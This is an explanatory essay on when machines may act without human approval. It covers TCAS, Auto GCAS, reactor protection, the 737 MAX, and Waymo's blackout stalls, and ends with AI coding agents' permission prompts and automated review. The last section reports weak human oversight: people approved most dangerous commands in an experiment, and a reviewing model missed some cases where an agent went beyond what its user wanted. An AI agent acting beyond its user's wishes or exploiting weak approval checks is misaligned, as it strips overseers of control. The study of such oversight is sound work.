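On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before the accident.

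| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 43 s | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS advises the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb; both aircraft start to descend |
| 33 s | The Tupolev's copilot points out the "climb" advisory; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down |
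| 29 s | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 22 s | TCAS advises the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 s | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't hear them |
| 8 s | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board |

The controller's information was older than that of TCAS. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so it could not show him that the Boeing was descending until 20 seconds before the collision. The BFU thinks he probably could not have found a safe instruction by then. He also had no display of TCAS advisories, and after he saw the Tupolev descend, he turned to a delayed airliner on another screen.

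He was working alone because his colleague was resting, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had switched off a visual alarm that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. It had also cut the direct phone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe, whose own alarm had gone off, tried to call him but couldn't get through.

The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their original altitude. If the Boeing crew had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed roughly that far beneath them. If the Tupolev crew had followed TCAS, they would have climbed while the Boeing descended. Either source of instructions could have kept the aircraft apart, but the crews followed different ones.

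### Which instruction prevails

Under training guidance from 1997, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, as ICAO, the UN aviation agency, noted in a letter. But the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority. The BFU found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Three months after the collision, it recommended that ICAO require pilots to obey TCAS.

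Under the European rule now in force, reproduced in CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never maneuver in the direction opposite to the advisory. Once they report the advisory, the controller must not try to change their flight path until they say they are clear of the conflict. During that time the controller is not responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and so has no duty to give instructions that might contradict TCAS.

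TCAS also had a flaw. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) explains that the older software would not reverse its advice while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude, even if one crew was ignoring it. The Boeing crew therefore kept getting advice to descend while the Tupolev descended with them. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, counts this as a contributing factor in the collision. Newer software handles such cases better, but it became mandatory for aircraft in European Community airspace only in December 2015.

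Simulations suggest that TCAS removes about 95 percent of the risk of a midair collision if pilots follow it. But in radar recordings from central Europe, pilots had responded correctly to only about 55 percent of first advisories after eight seconds. The other responses were too weak, too strong or in the wrong direction. Most of these encounters would not have ended in a collision, but the recordings show that much of the remaining risk comes from how pilots carry out the machine's decision.

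### A system that waits until the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes the controls itself. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop the system, attributes 75 percent of F-16 deaths to "controlled flight into terrain", in which a working aircraft hits the ground. The pilot may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious, for instance. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of these crashes.

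The software uses GPS and a digital map of the terrain to predict the aircraft's path and calculate whether it can still pull up in time. It starts the recovery only "at the last instant", as AFRL puts it. On an F-16, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls the nose up hard.

Suppose the aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 900 km/h, so it loses 125 meters of height every second. If it takes one second to roll upright and start pulling up, and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity then uses about 210 meters to level the aircraft, the recovery has to begin about 340 meters above the ground, plus a safety margin. A system that first gave the pilot five seconds to respond would need to warn at about 960 meters. Pilots who fly low on purpose would get many needless warnings, and a warning would not help an unconscious pilot.

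Waiting until the last instant keeps the system from interfering and also makes it more likely to be right when it acts. A pilot who is in control and wants to live will normally have pulled up by then, so the lack of a response is good evidence that something is wrong. But waiting leaves almost no time to correct an error in the map or the calculation.

Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a student who went from losing control to full recovery in just under 30 seconds. Someone else had noticed the danger and was calling for the student to pull up, but Auto GCAS made the recovery, starting at 8,760 feet and 652 knots (about 1,200 km/h). Popular Science reports two cases from 2020 in which pilots fainted from the force of a turn or pull-up and the system took over, at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots regained consciousness during the recovery and helped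 complete it.

AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* counts 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The totals depend on the date and on which types of aircraft they include. Counting a save also requires judging what would have happened without the system, though there is little doubt when a pilot is unconscious in a steep dive.

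The system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure in tests completed in 2010, according to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command. The true failure rate is therefore probably below about 1 in 560. The system needs no action from the pilot, who can override it, according to Defence Blog. The US Navy is now adopting it for its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

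### Nuclear plants and the first half hour

Instruments in a nuclear reactor continuously measure conditions such as power, pressure and temperature. If a reading crosses a set limit, the protection system shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator's approval. In a common design, it cuts the current to electromagnets that hold the control rods above the core. The rods fall into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction.

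Just after a nuclear reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces about 6 percent of its full-power heat, and an hour later it still produces more than 1 percent. The emergency cooling pumps and valves therefore have to operate automatically too, and the tanks must hold enough water to last until people can take over.

*Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), from the British nuclear regulator ONR, states that no human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes after a fault that the plant's design has to withstand. Operators may act sooner, but the designer may not count on them to do so.

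| Guidance | Time before the design may rely on operators | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| ONR, Britain | About 30 minutes | When the control room is alerted |
| Association of Western European regulators | 30 minutes | When the fault occurs |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | For example, 30 minutes in the control room and 60 elsewhere in the plant | The analyst must justify the timing for each design |

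If instruments take five minutes to detect a fault, the British period ends five minutes later than the Western European one. Germany has also long used 30 minutes, while Japanese safety analyses have traditionally used 10 minutes. The United States has no single period for all plants and relies more on showing that a crew can finish a particular task in time.

ONR considers errors most likely just after a fault begins, when people face many alarms and don't yet understand what is happening. It based the 30-minute rule on this concern, not on timing operators. The rule gives operators time to think and forces designers to build systems that can handle the fault without them.

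Suppose a crew could realistically diagnose a fault in 12 minutes and open a valve in 8. They would finish at minute 20, but the designer may not assume that they start opening the valve before minute 30, and so must assume that they finish at minute 38. If the valve has to be open by minute 45, the design passes with 7 minutes to spare. If it has to be open by minute 25, the designer should automate the valve or provide more cooling water, even though a real crew would probably have opened it in time.

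ONR allows exceptions for simple cases. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already in control of the crane, and the right response is always to stop, so a designer can assume a much faster reaction. If an older plant can't meet the rule, its operator has to justify any reliance on early human action and show why automation isn't reasonably practicable.

Operators can start a safety system themselves if they notice a problem before the instruments detect it. But they should not be able to switch off one that is working correctly while the signal that triggered it persists. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 shows why. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators soon cut back the flow because a misleading reading suggested there was too much water. About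 half of the core melted. The presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

Automatic shutdown protects only against the danger it was designed for. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as intended when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

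The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the controls feel too light when the nose was unusually high relative to the oncoming air. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft.

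Each activation could last about nine seconds and tilt the tail by as much as 2.5 degrees. A pilot could counter it with a switch on the control column. But if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

On October 29, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave readings about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the copilot, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

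On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight just after takeoff. Boeing had already reminded pilots of the switches that cut electric power to the tail control. The crew used them within a minute of MCAS's first activation, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the tail back by hand. They restored power, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

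Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize an unwanted activation and counter it. US guidance allowed about four seconds for this. In 2020, a congressional committee reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. The system could act without pilots' approval, but its safety depended on them responding quickly whenever it acted wrongly.

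In November 2020, the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again with new software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and weakly enough that pilots can overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Pilots also get training on it.

### When acting first is worth the risk

Let f be the share of activations in which there is no real danger, and H the harm a needless activation does. Let L be the loss if nobody acts on a real danger, and q the probability that a person would respond correctly in time if asked. Assume that asking would prevent the needless activations. The machine should then act first if

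fH < (1 − f)(1 − q)L

Suppose half of all activations are needless. A needless activation does 1 unit of harm, a crash does 10,000, and the pilot would respond in time nine times out of ten. Acting first then does an average of 0.5 units of harm per activation, and asking the pilot first does 500. But if a needless activation did as much harm as a crash, acting first would be better only if fewer than one activation in eleven was needless.

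Five conditions for standing authority follow from this. The trigger should be narrow and the sensing independent, to keep f low. The action should do less harm than waiting. A human should have a working override, to limit the harm when the action is wrong. People should review the action afterwards to check the designer's estimates of f and H.

| Condition | TCAS | Auto GCAS | Reactor protection | MCAS as first built |
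|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only if the sensor works |
| Independent sensing | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Action less harmful than waiting | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Working human override | Yes, if following the advice would endanger the aircraft | Yes | People can start it but not cancel it | Poor |
| Review afterwards | Yes, but the fix was slow | Yes | Yes | Too late |

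### Testing the conditions

A trigger is narrow if it is measurable and rarely occurs without the danger. Auto GCAS comes closest to this, since almost no pilot in control lets an aircraft get that close to the ground. The trigger for TCAS is less narrow. In Europe, more than two-thirds of its resolution advisories begin while the aircraft still have the separation that controllers must maintain, often because one is climbing or descending fast toward a safe level. Needless advisories may be one reason pilots respond poorly. In a simulation, a newer version of the system cut the number of advisories by about 60 percent. Permission for an AI agent to act "in an emergency" would be too vague to meet this condition.

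MCAS was designed to act only at a high angle of attack with the flaps up and the autopilot off. But a broken sensor could falsely indicate a high angle of attack for the rest of the flight, and nothing limited how often MCAS could act. A narrow permission therefore has to limit how much the machine can do in total, as well as when it can act.

Independent sensing keeps one fault from causing both a wrong reading and a wrong action. Many reactors have four separate channels for each important measurement and shut down if any two detect a problem. If each channel has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, the chance that two or more faulty channels cause a needless shutdown is about 1 in 1,700, and the chance that three or more prevent a necessary shutdown is about 1 in 250,000. With a single channel, the chance of either error would be 1 in 100.

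These figures hold only if the channels fail independently. On Air France 447, ice probably blocked several airspeed probes at once. TCAS doesn't depend on the controller's judgment, but both rely on the altitude that an aircraft's transponder reports. Auto GCAS depends on a stored map. MCAS now uses two sensors. When they disagree, the software can't determine which one is wrong, but it can do nothing, which is reasonable only if doing nothing is fairly safe.

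The designer also has to compare the harm of acting needlessly with the harm of waiting when action is needed. A needless reactor shutdown loses the owner electricity sales, a needless pull-up ruins a practice attack, and most resolution advisories move an aircraft by a few hundred feet. These harms are minor compared with the accidents that the actions can prevent. A needless MCAS activation could crash an aircraft that was flying normally, and pilots had other ways to avoid the danger MCAS was meant to prevent, including a separate stall warning. Letting the Cruise robotaxi pull over after a collision also failed this test, because moving could do far more harm than waiting.

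How easy it should be to override a machine depends on whether a wrong override or a wrong action does more harm, which is why the lessons from the four systems seem to conflict. Three Mile Island suggests making overrides hard. A reactor that shuts down needlessly is safe, so there is little reason to let a confused operator reverse the decision in the first minutes. The 737 MAX suggests making overrides easy when the machine's own mistake can kill within minutes. People then need an override that works immediately, and they have to know that the system exists. The Ethiopian crew used the correct switches and still could not regain control, so designers should test an override in the worst conditions in which somebody might need it.

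Overrides are also risky when several parties have to act together. A pilot who disregards TCAS can also defeat the other aircraft's protection, as happened at Überlingen. The rule therefore lets pilots disregard TCAS only if following it would endanger the aircraft, even when a controller gives a contrary instruction.

Review afterwards can replace some of the checking a person would otherwise do beforehand, but only if it comes in time. US nuclear plants generally have to report an unplanned automatic shutdown to the regulator within four hours. The review of TCAS led to a fix, but slowly. EUROCONTROL lists the same software flaw as a factor in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan, a year before Überlingen and 14 years before the deadline for the new software.

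The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, the night before the crash. An extra pilot was in the cockpit, and the crew regained control by cutting power to the tail. But their maintenance report didn't mention this or the continuous stall warning, and the aircraft took off again the next morning. After the crash, the FAA estimated that about 15 more crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the software, yet it let the fleet keep flying. A review that starts after the next flight can't protect the people on it, so a machine should lose its standing authority after a serious malfunction until somebody has found the cause.

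## Having enough people to answer at the worst moment

Standing authority covers only actions people anticipated, so machines still have to refer other decisions to a person. Companies usually employ enough people to answer these requests on an ordinary day. But a power cut or a flood can make every machine in a city need help at the same moment, and most then have to wait. This happened to Waymo in San Francisco on December 20, 2025.

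### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes asked a remote agent to confirm it was safe to cross, and waited at the intersection for the reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, according to its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout.

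The timeline below combines two filings to California's Public Utilities Commission, one from Waymo (2026) and the other the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). SFMTA also wrote on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, but the cars have little trouble for several hours |
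| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking the way to another fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
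| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak |

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m. they also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. Only 829 Waymos entered the affected area during those hours, so many must have stopped more than once, though the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes the stops as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. After over 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA.

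The city received 42 reports about driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the true numbers are much higher, because staff had more urgent things to do than file reports. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

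Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie finally phoned Waymo's chief executive. The company had had a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers in another emergency spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same hotline without getting effective help, until the mayor sent a text message.

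Almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives said they had wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic (The Voice of San Francisco). Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the disruption an "operational management failure".

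Waymo at first refused to give regulators the number of stops, citing trade secrets, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. It released the number three weeks later. At the hearing, its representatives declined to say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity. They also did not say how many extra staff the company had hired to handle surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

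### Why staffing for the average fails

On an ordinary day, cars run into trouble independently, so their questions arrive at a fairly steady rate. In an invented example, a fleet of 1,500 cars sends one question per car per hour, and an agent takes 20 seconds to answer each. On average, about eight agents would be busy, and the company would need more than 18 only about 0.1% of the time. A company with 70 agents would seem to have far too many.

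Now suppose a blackout makes each car send a question every five minutes while it is moving. At first the cars send 300 questions a minute, but 70 agents can answer only 210. The backlog stops growing only once 450 cars are stuck, because stuck cars send no new questions and the 1,050 still moving send just 210 a minute. Each stuck car waits about two minutes for an answer.

Let N be the number of cars, T the time a car drives between questions, s the time an agent needs per answer and c the number of agents. When the agents can't keep up:

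cars stuck = N − cT/s

average time stuck = Ns/c − T

| Agents | Cars stuck at any time | Time stuck per question |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 975 | 9.3 minutes |
| 70 | 450 | 2.1 minutes |
| 90 | 150 | 33 seconds |
| 110 | about 94 (nearly all being answered) | about 20 seconds |

Cutting the number of agents from 70 to 35 makes each wait more than four times as long. Adding a third more agents, for a total of about 94, is enough to keep up and removes most of the problem.

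The real bottleneck seems to have been narrower than the one in this example. Even if the cars had crossed all 7,000 dark signals in one hour and asked one question at each, they would have sent only 117 questions a minute. Seventy agents taking 20 seconds per answer could have handled that easily. So the answers probably took much longer, or far fewer agents were available, or the cars asked repeatedly and about other things. Waymo's public accounts don't show which of these happened.

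Before Waymo explained the jams, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the company might have lost its wireless connections, or that the cars might have rejected the agents' advice. He also suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests might have caused longer delays than a lack of staff alone would. Photographs from that night showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. A car boxed in by another still can't move after an agent responds, and it may have to send another request later.

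### Network delay and the number of agents

In February 2026, Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty, one for every 43 vehicles, working in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only the Event Response Team, which is based in the United States and counts toward the 70, could move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Fewer than 70 people could therefore have cleared the way for an ambulance.

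At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how Waymo could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during an emergency in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, replied that their location had made no difference in the blackout. The network delays that companies reported to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey support his claim.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case, if reported |
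|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 ms | |
| Nuro | 200 ms | |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 ms | |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | |

Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds, and Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

Sending a question to an agent abroad instead of one in the United States adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip. In the example with 70 agents, a stuck car waits 129 seconds. A faster network wouldn't shorten that wait, because the agents are already answering as fast as they can and the cars would only join the queue sooner. But if each answer took an agent one second longer, every wait would grow by 21 seconds. A company that wants shorter waits in a surge should improve the agents' screens and the wording of questions before it improves the network.

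Network delay matters much more when a person drives the car remotely. Tesla allows its remote staff to do this at up to 10 miles per hour, and the senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. More agents can't help a car that has lost its connection. The San Francisco blackout also disrupted cellular networks, so a car needs a safe way to get out of the road without help.

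### Remedies compared

The next table applies five remedies to the example with 1,500 cars and 70 agents, in which 450 cars are stuck.

| Remedy | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer urgent questions first (5% of the total) | Still 450 stuck, but urgent cars wait only about 20 seconds | Somebody has to know which cars are urgent |
| Give one answer to all cars in the area, removing 80% of questions | About 20 stuck | A wrong answer misleads every car |
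| Raise the threshold for asking as the backlog grows, halving the questions | About 48 stuck | Cars rely on their own judgment in unusual conditions |
| Bring in 40 reserve agents | About 94 stuck | They may arrive too late |
| Park 500 cars | About 65 stuck | Riders lose their trips, and the cars need somewhere to go |

Waymo can now answer many cars at once by marking a region as blacked out, so that they treat dark signals there as expected and send questions about them less often. It also has an alert for sudden increases in such questions, which should help managers react before a long queue forms. But police officers were directing traffic by hand at some intersections during the blackout, and a car set to treat every signal as a four-way stop still has to detect an officer waving it back. The marking also covers only blackouts, so it would not help cars that stop for a flood.

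During a surge, the cars can raise their threshold for asking for help, a rule that Saketos and colleagues derived for language models. Nobody has to identify the cause of the surge, but the rule is only as safe as the cars' unaided judgment, which designers can measure beforehand on recorded cases.

If one question in 20 is urgent and agents answer those first, the other cars wait only about six seconds longer than they would without triage. Waymo told the hearing that it had created a triage system. But a car at a dark intersection may not detect that an ambulance is stuck two blocks back, and the dispatchers who knew this were on hold. Agents also have to consider how cars affect one another, since freeing the car at the front of a line may let several others go.

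The hotline therefore needs staff who do nothing else during a surge. A handful could probably have answered nearly every call immediately, even if police officers and firefighters had been phoning too. The dispatchers' 31 calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes over about five hours, an average of about 0.5 callers on the line at a time, and most of those minutes were spent waiting.

Reserve agents help most when the shortage is moderate. In the example, the first 24 cut the number of stuck cars from 450 to about 100, and adding more makes little difference. During the blackout, five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge, which was enough time to call people in. An earthquake would come without such warning. Agents who normally serve other cities can help immediately, unless the same event has hit those cities too.

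Cars that can't drive on also need people to retrieve them in person. If eight crews each took 45 minutes per car, 64 retrievals would take six hours, and longer if the crews had to get through the same traffic jams. One idea raised at the hearing was for Waymo to get this help from companies like DoorDash, whose delivery workers are already on the streets.

### Taking cars off the road early

In the example, 70 agents can keep up with at most 1,120 cars. Each car on the road beyond that number means one more car stuck, so a company can end the backlog by withdrawing only part of its fleet.

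It does have to act before the streets jam. In San Francisco, reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service, probably because cars finishing trips or returning to the depot still had to cross dark intersections. Mission Local (2025) reports that the company announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m. Parking cars at the nearest safe curb would mean crossing fewer intersections than sending them back to the depot, although an occupied car also has to let its riders out somewhere reasonable.

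Waymo has since withdrawn its cars several times because of bad weather. Five days after the blackout, it paused service across the Bay Area in response to a flash flood warning (KTVU, *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*). In May 2026, it suspended service in six US cities, but only after cars had driven onto flooded roads (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026).

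On November 18, 2026, Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet before a storm and paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents. At least two cars still got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, and *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) describes several causing traffic jams. This outcome looks much better than that of the blackout, but it doesn't show whether Waymo could now handle a similar surge, because a flood closes particular streets while a blackout can trigger a request for human help at every intersection.

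Managers find it hard to withdraw early because the cost is certain and the emergency may not come. Suppose that parking 500 cars for an evening loses $50,000 in fares, and that a serious jam would do $1 million of harm, most of it to other people. Parking them is worthwhile if it prevents a jam more than one time in 20. A company that counts only its own losses, say $100,000, would wait until the chance of a jam was above one in two.

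### California's 2026 rules

California's new rules make some of this planning compulsory. The DMV announced them on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds. When local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars, companies must direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes of receiving the message. Some provisions took effect at once and others later. The state law behind the rules set a deadline of July 1, 2026, for the 30-second phone line.

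Thirty seconds is much better than 53 minutes, but the limit only covers reaching a person, who then needs the authority and tools to move the car. The rules also require companies to give first responders access to a manual override, which should help when remote staff can't move the car.

The two-minute limit has a similar gap. The California DMV's explanation of the rules describes the duty as issuing "direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area. A car that receives the instruction may still be boxed in or need help to get out. On the night of the blackout, the city sent companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area of a fire, but at 5:43 a dispatcher was calling about a Waymo fully blocking the street. A prompt instruction might have kept that car away, but it would not have been enough to move the car if it was already stuck. Regulators should also record when the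 last car leaves.

The rules also require companies to report immobilized vehicles and allow the department to limit fleet sizes for public safety. The department could use that power to stop a company from adding cars faster than it adds people to help them.

### Rehearsing a surge

SFMTA wants companies to test their emergency plans with city agencies, first in tabletop exercises and then, if a city asks, on the road. Koopman has proposed mock disaster drills at Waymo's testing facilities, with city officials taking part. Neither explains how to test the queue itself, but a company could do it in four steps.

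1. **Simulate the surge.** Engineers take the recorded positions of the fleet at a busy hour, make every car unsure at once, and calculate how many would be stuck. They repeat this with more cars, slower answers and half the agents missing.
2. **Test the agents.** The company sends recorded questions with known answers to the staff who happen to be on duty, without telling them in advance, while a separate team handles real requests. It measures the slowest answers and the share of wrong ones as well as the average time.
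3. **Test the managers.** They see only the information they would have in a real emergency, including a power company's optimistic forecast, and must decide when to withdraw cars. The company should set a trigger beforehand, such as 50 cars waiting for more than a minute, and give the manager on duty authority to act on it.
4. **Test the connection with the city.** Dispatchers phone the hotline during the simulated surge and ask for a particular car to be moved. The clock stops when the street is clear.

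Each exercise should also take away something the plan depends on. Waymo's facilities lost power in the blackout, so a plan that sends every car to the depot could fail when the company most needs it. Smith and his colleague Matthew Wansley have called for planning for lost communications and for overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews.

Recent outages suggest other scenarios to rehearse. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that dozens of Waymos stalled in gridlock after the July 4, 2026 fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Several ran out of battery, and crews had to tow them. A 20-minute rehearsal would be too short to reveal the battery problem. The date of the fireworks was also known long in advance, so the company could have planned for fewer cars nearby and more staff on duty.

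On March 31, more than 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China, some of them on elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure", so the stoppage may have been unrelated to a backlog of questions. But it overwhelmed or disabled at least part of the help system. One passenger filmed his calls for help being cut off repeatedly while trucks sped past on both sides, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. A rehearsal should therefore include calls from riders as well as questions from cars.

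SFMTA also wants companies to update their plans as their fleets and service areas grow. In the example, 70 agents would pass a rehearsal with 1,000 cars, but the same 70 agents would leave 450 cars stuck in a fleet of 1,500.

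## AI agents that ask for permission

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps by itself. Developers have their agents ask for permission before actions that could do harm, such as deleting files or spending money. But users approve almost every request, so their approval is a weak check even when nothing is urgent. A robotaxi company has a team to answer its cars' questions, but an agent usually has only its user to ask, who may be asleep. If nobody answers, the agent usually doesn't act, which is the wrong response to some emergencies.

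### What triggers a prompt

Coding agents mostly ask for permission when they are about to leave a protected area. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. A separate approval policy determines when it has to ask. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, requests for approval include editing files outside the permitted folders, using a blocked network connection and opening a new website. Anthropic's Claude Code has a stricter manual mode, which asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*.

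Agents that do office work ask for permission mainly when an action would affect other people or outside services. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent that stops to ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system. OpenAI's workplace agents need human approval by default for actions that change data, according to its *Workspace agents security overview*.

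The user typically sees a card that names the app and describes the proposed action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists her options as declining, allowing the action once, allowing all future low-risk actions through the same account, and sometimes allowing everything from then on. The description of the card doesn't mention a deadline or what happens if she ignores it, and she would need to know both to answer an urgent request well.

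OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system for agents that requires a security check for every purchase. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and confirms with her face or fingerprint. OpenAI expects users to delegate more of the purchasing process over time.

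For coding agents, a second AI model now answers many of the permission requests that used to go to the user. Claude Code's "auto mode" works this way and is now the default for new interactive sessions. Codex has a similar option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use of the Codex option. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and rejected 7. In four of those seven, Codex found a safer way to continue, so it had to stop and ask the user only three times instead of 720.

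### How carefully people answer

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse when a question seems worth thinking about.

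An experiment gives better evidence that people approve requests carelessly. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, which looks like alarm fatigue.

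The reviewing model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only 6 that the model had let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. The human check would have added almost nothing to the model's review, and it would have interrupted everyone dozens of times.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so real users may be more careful. The reviewing model also does somewhat worse on real mistakes. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic doesn't recommend the model as a substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but points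 out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the experiment still got through.

Many users have stopped reading permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62 percent of users have at some point switched them off or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. About half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve certain commands automatically. Most of those rules are so broad that they let the agent run almost any program.

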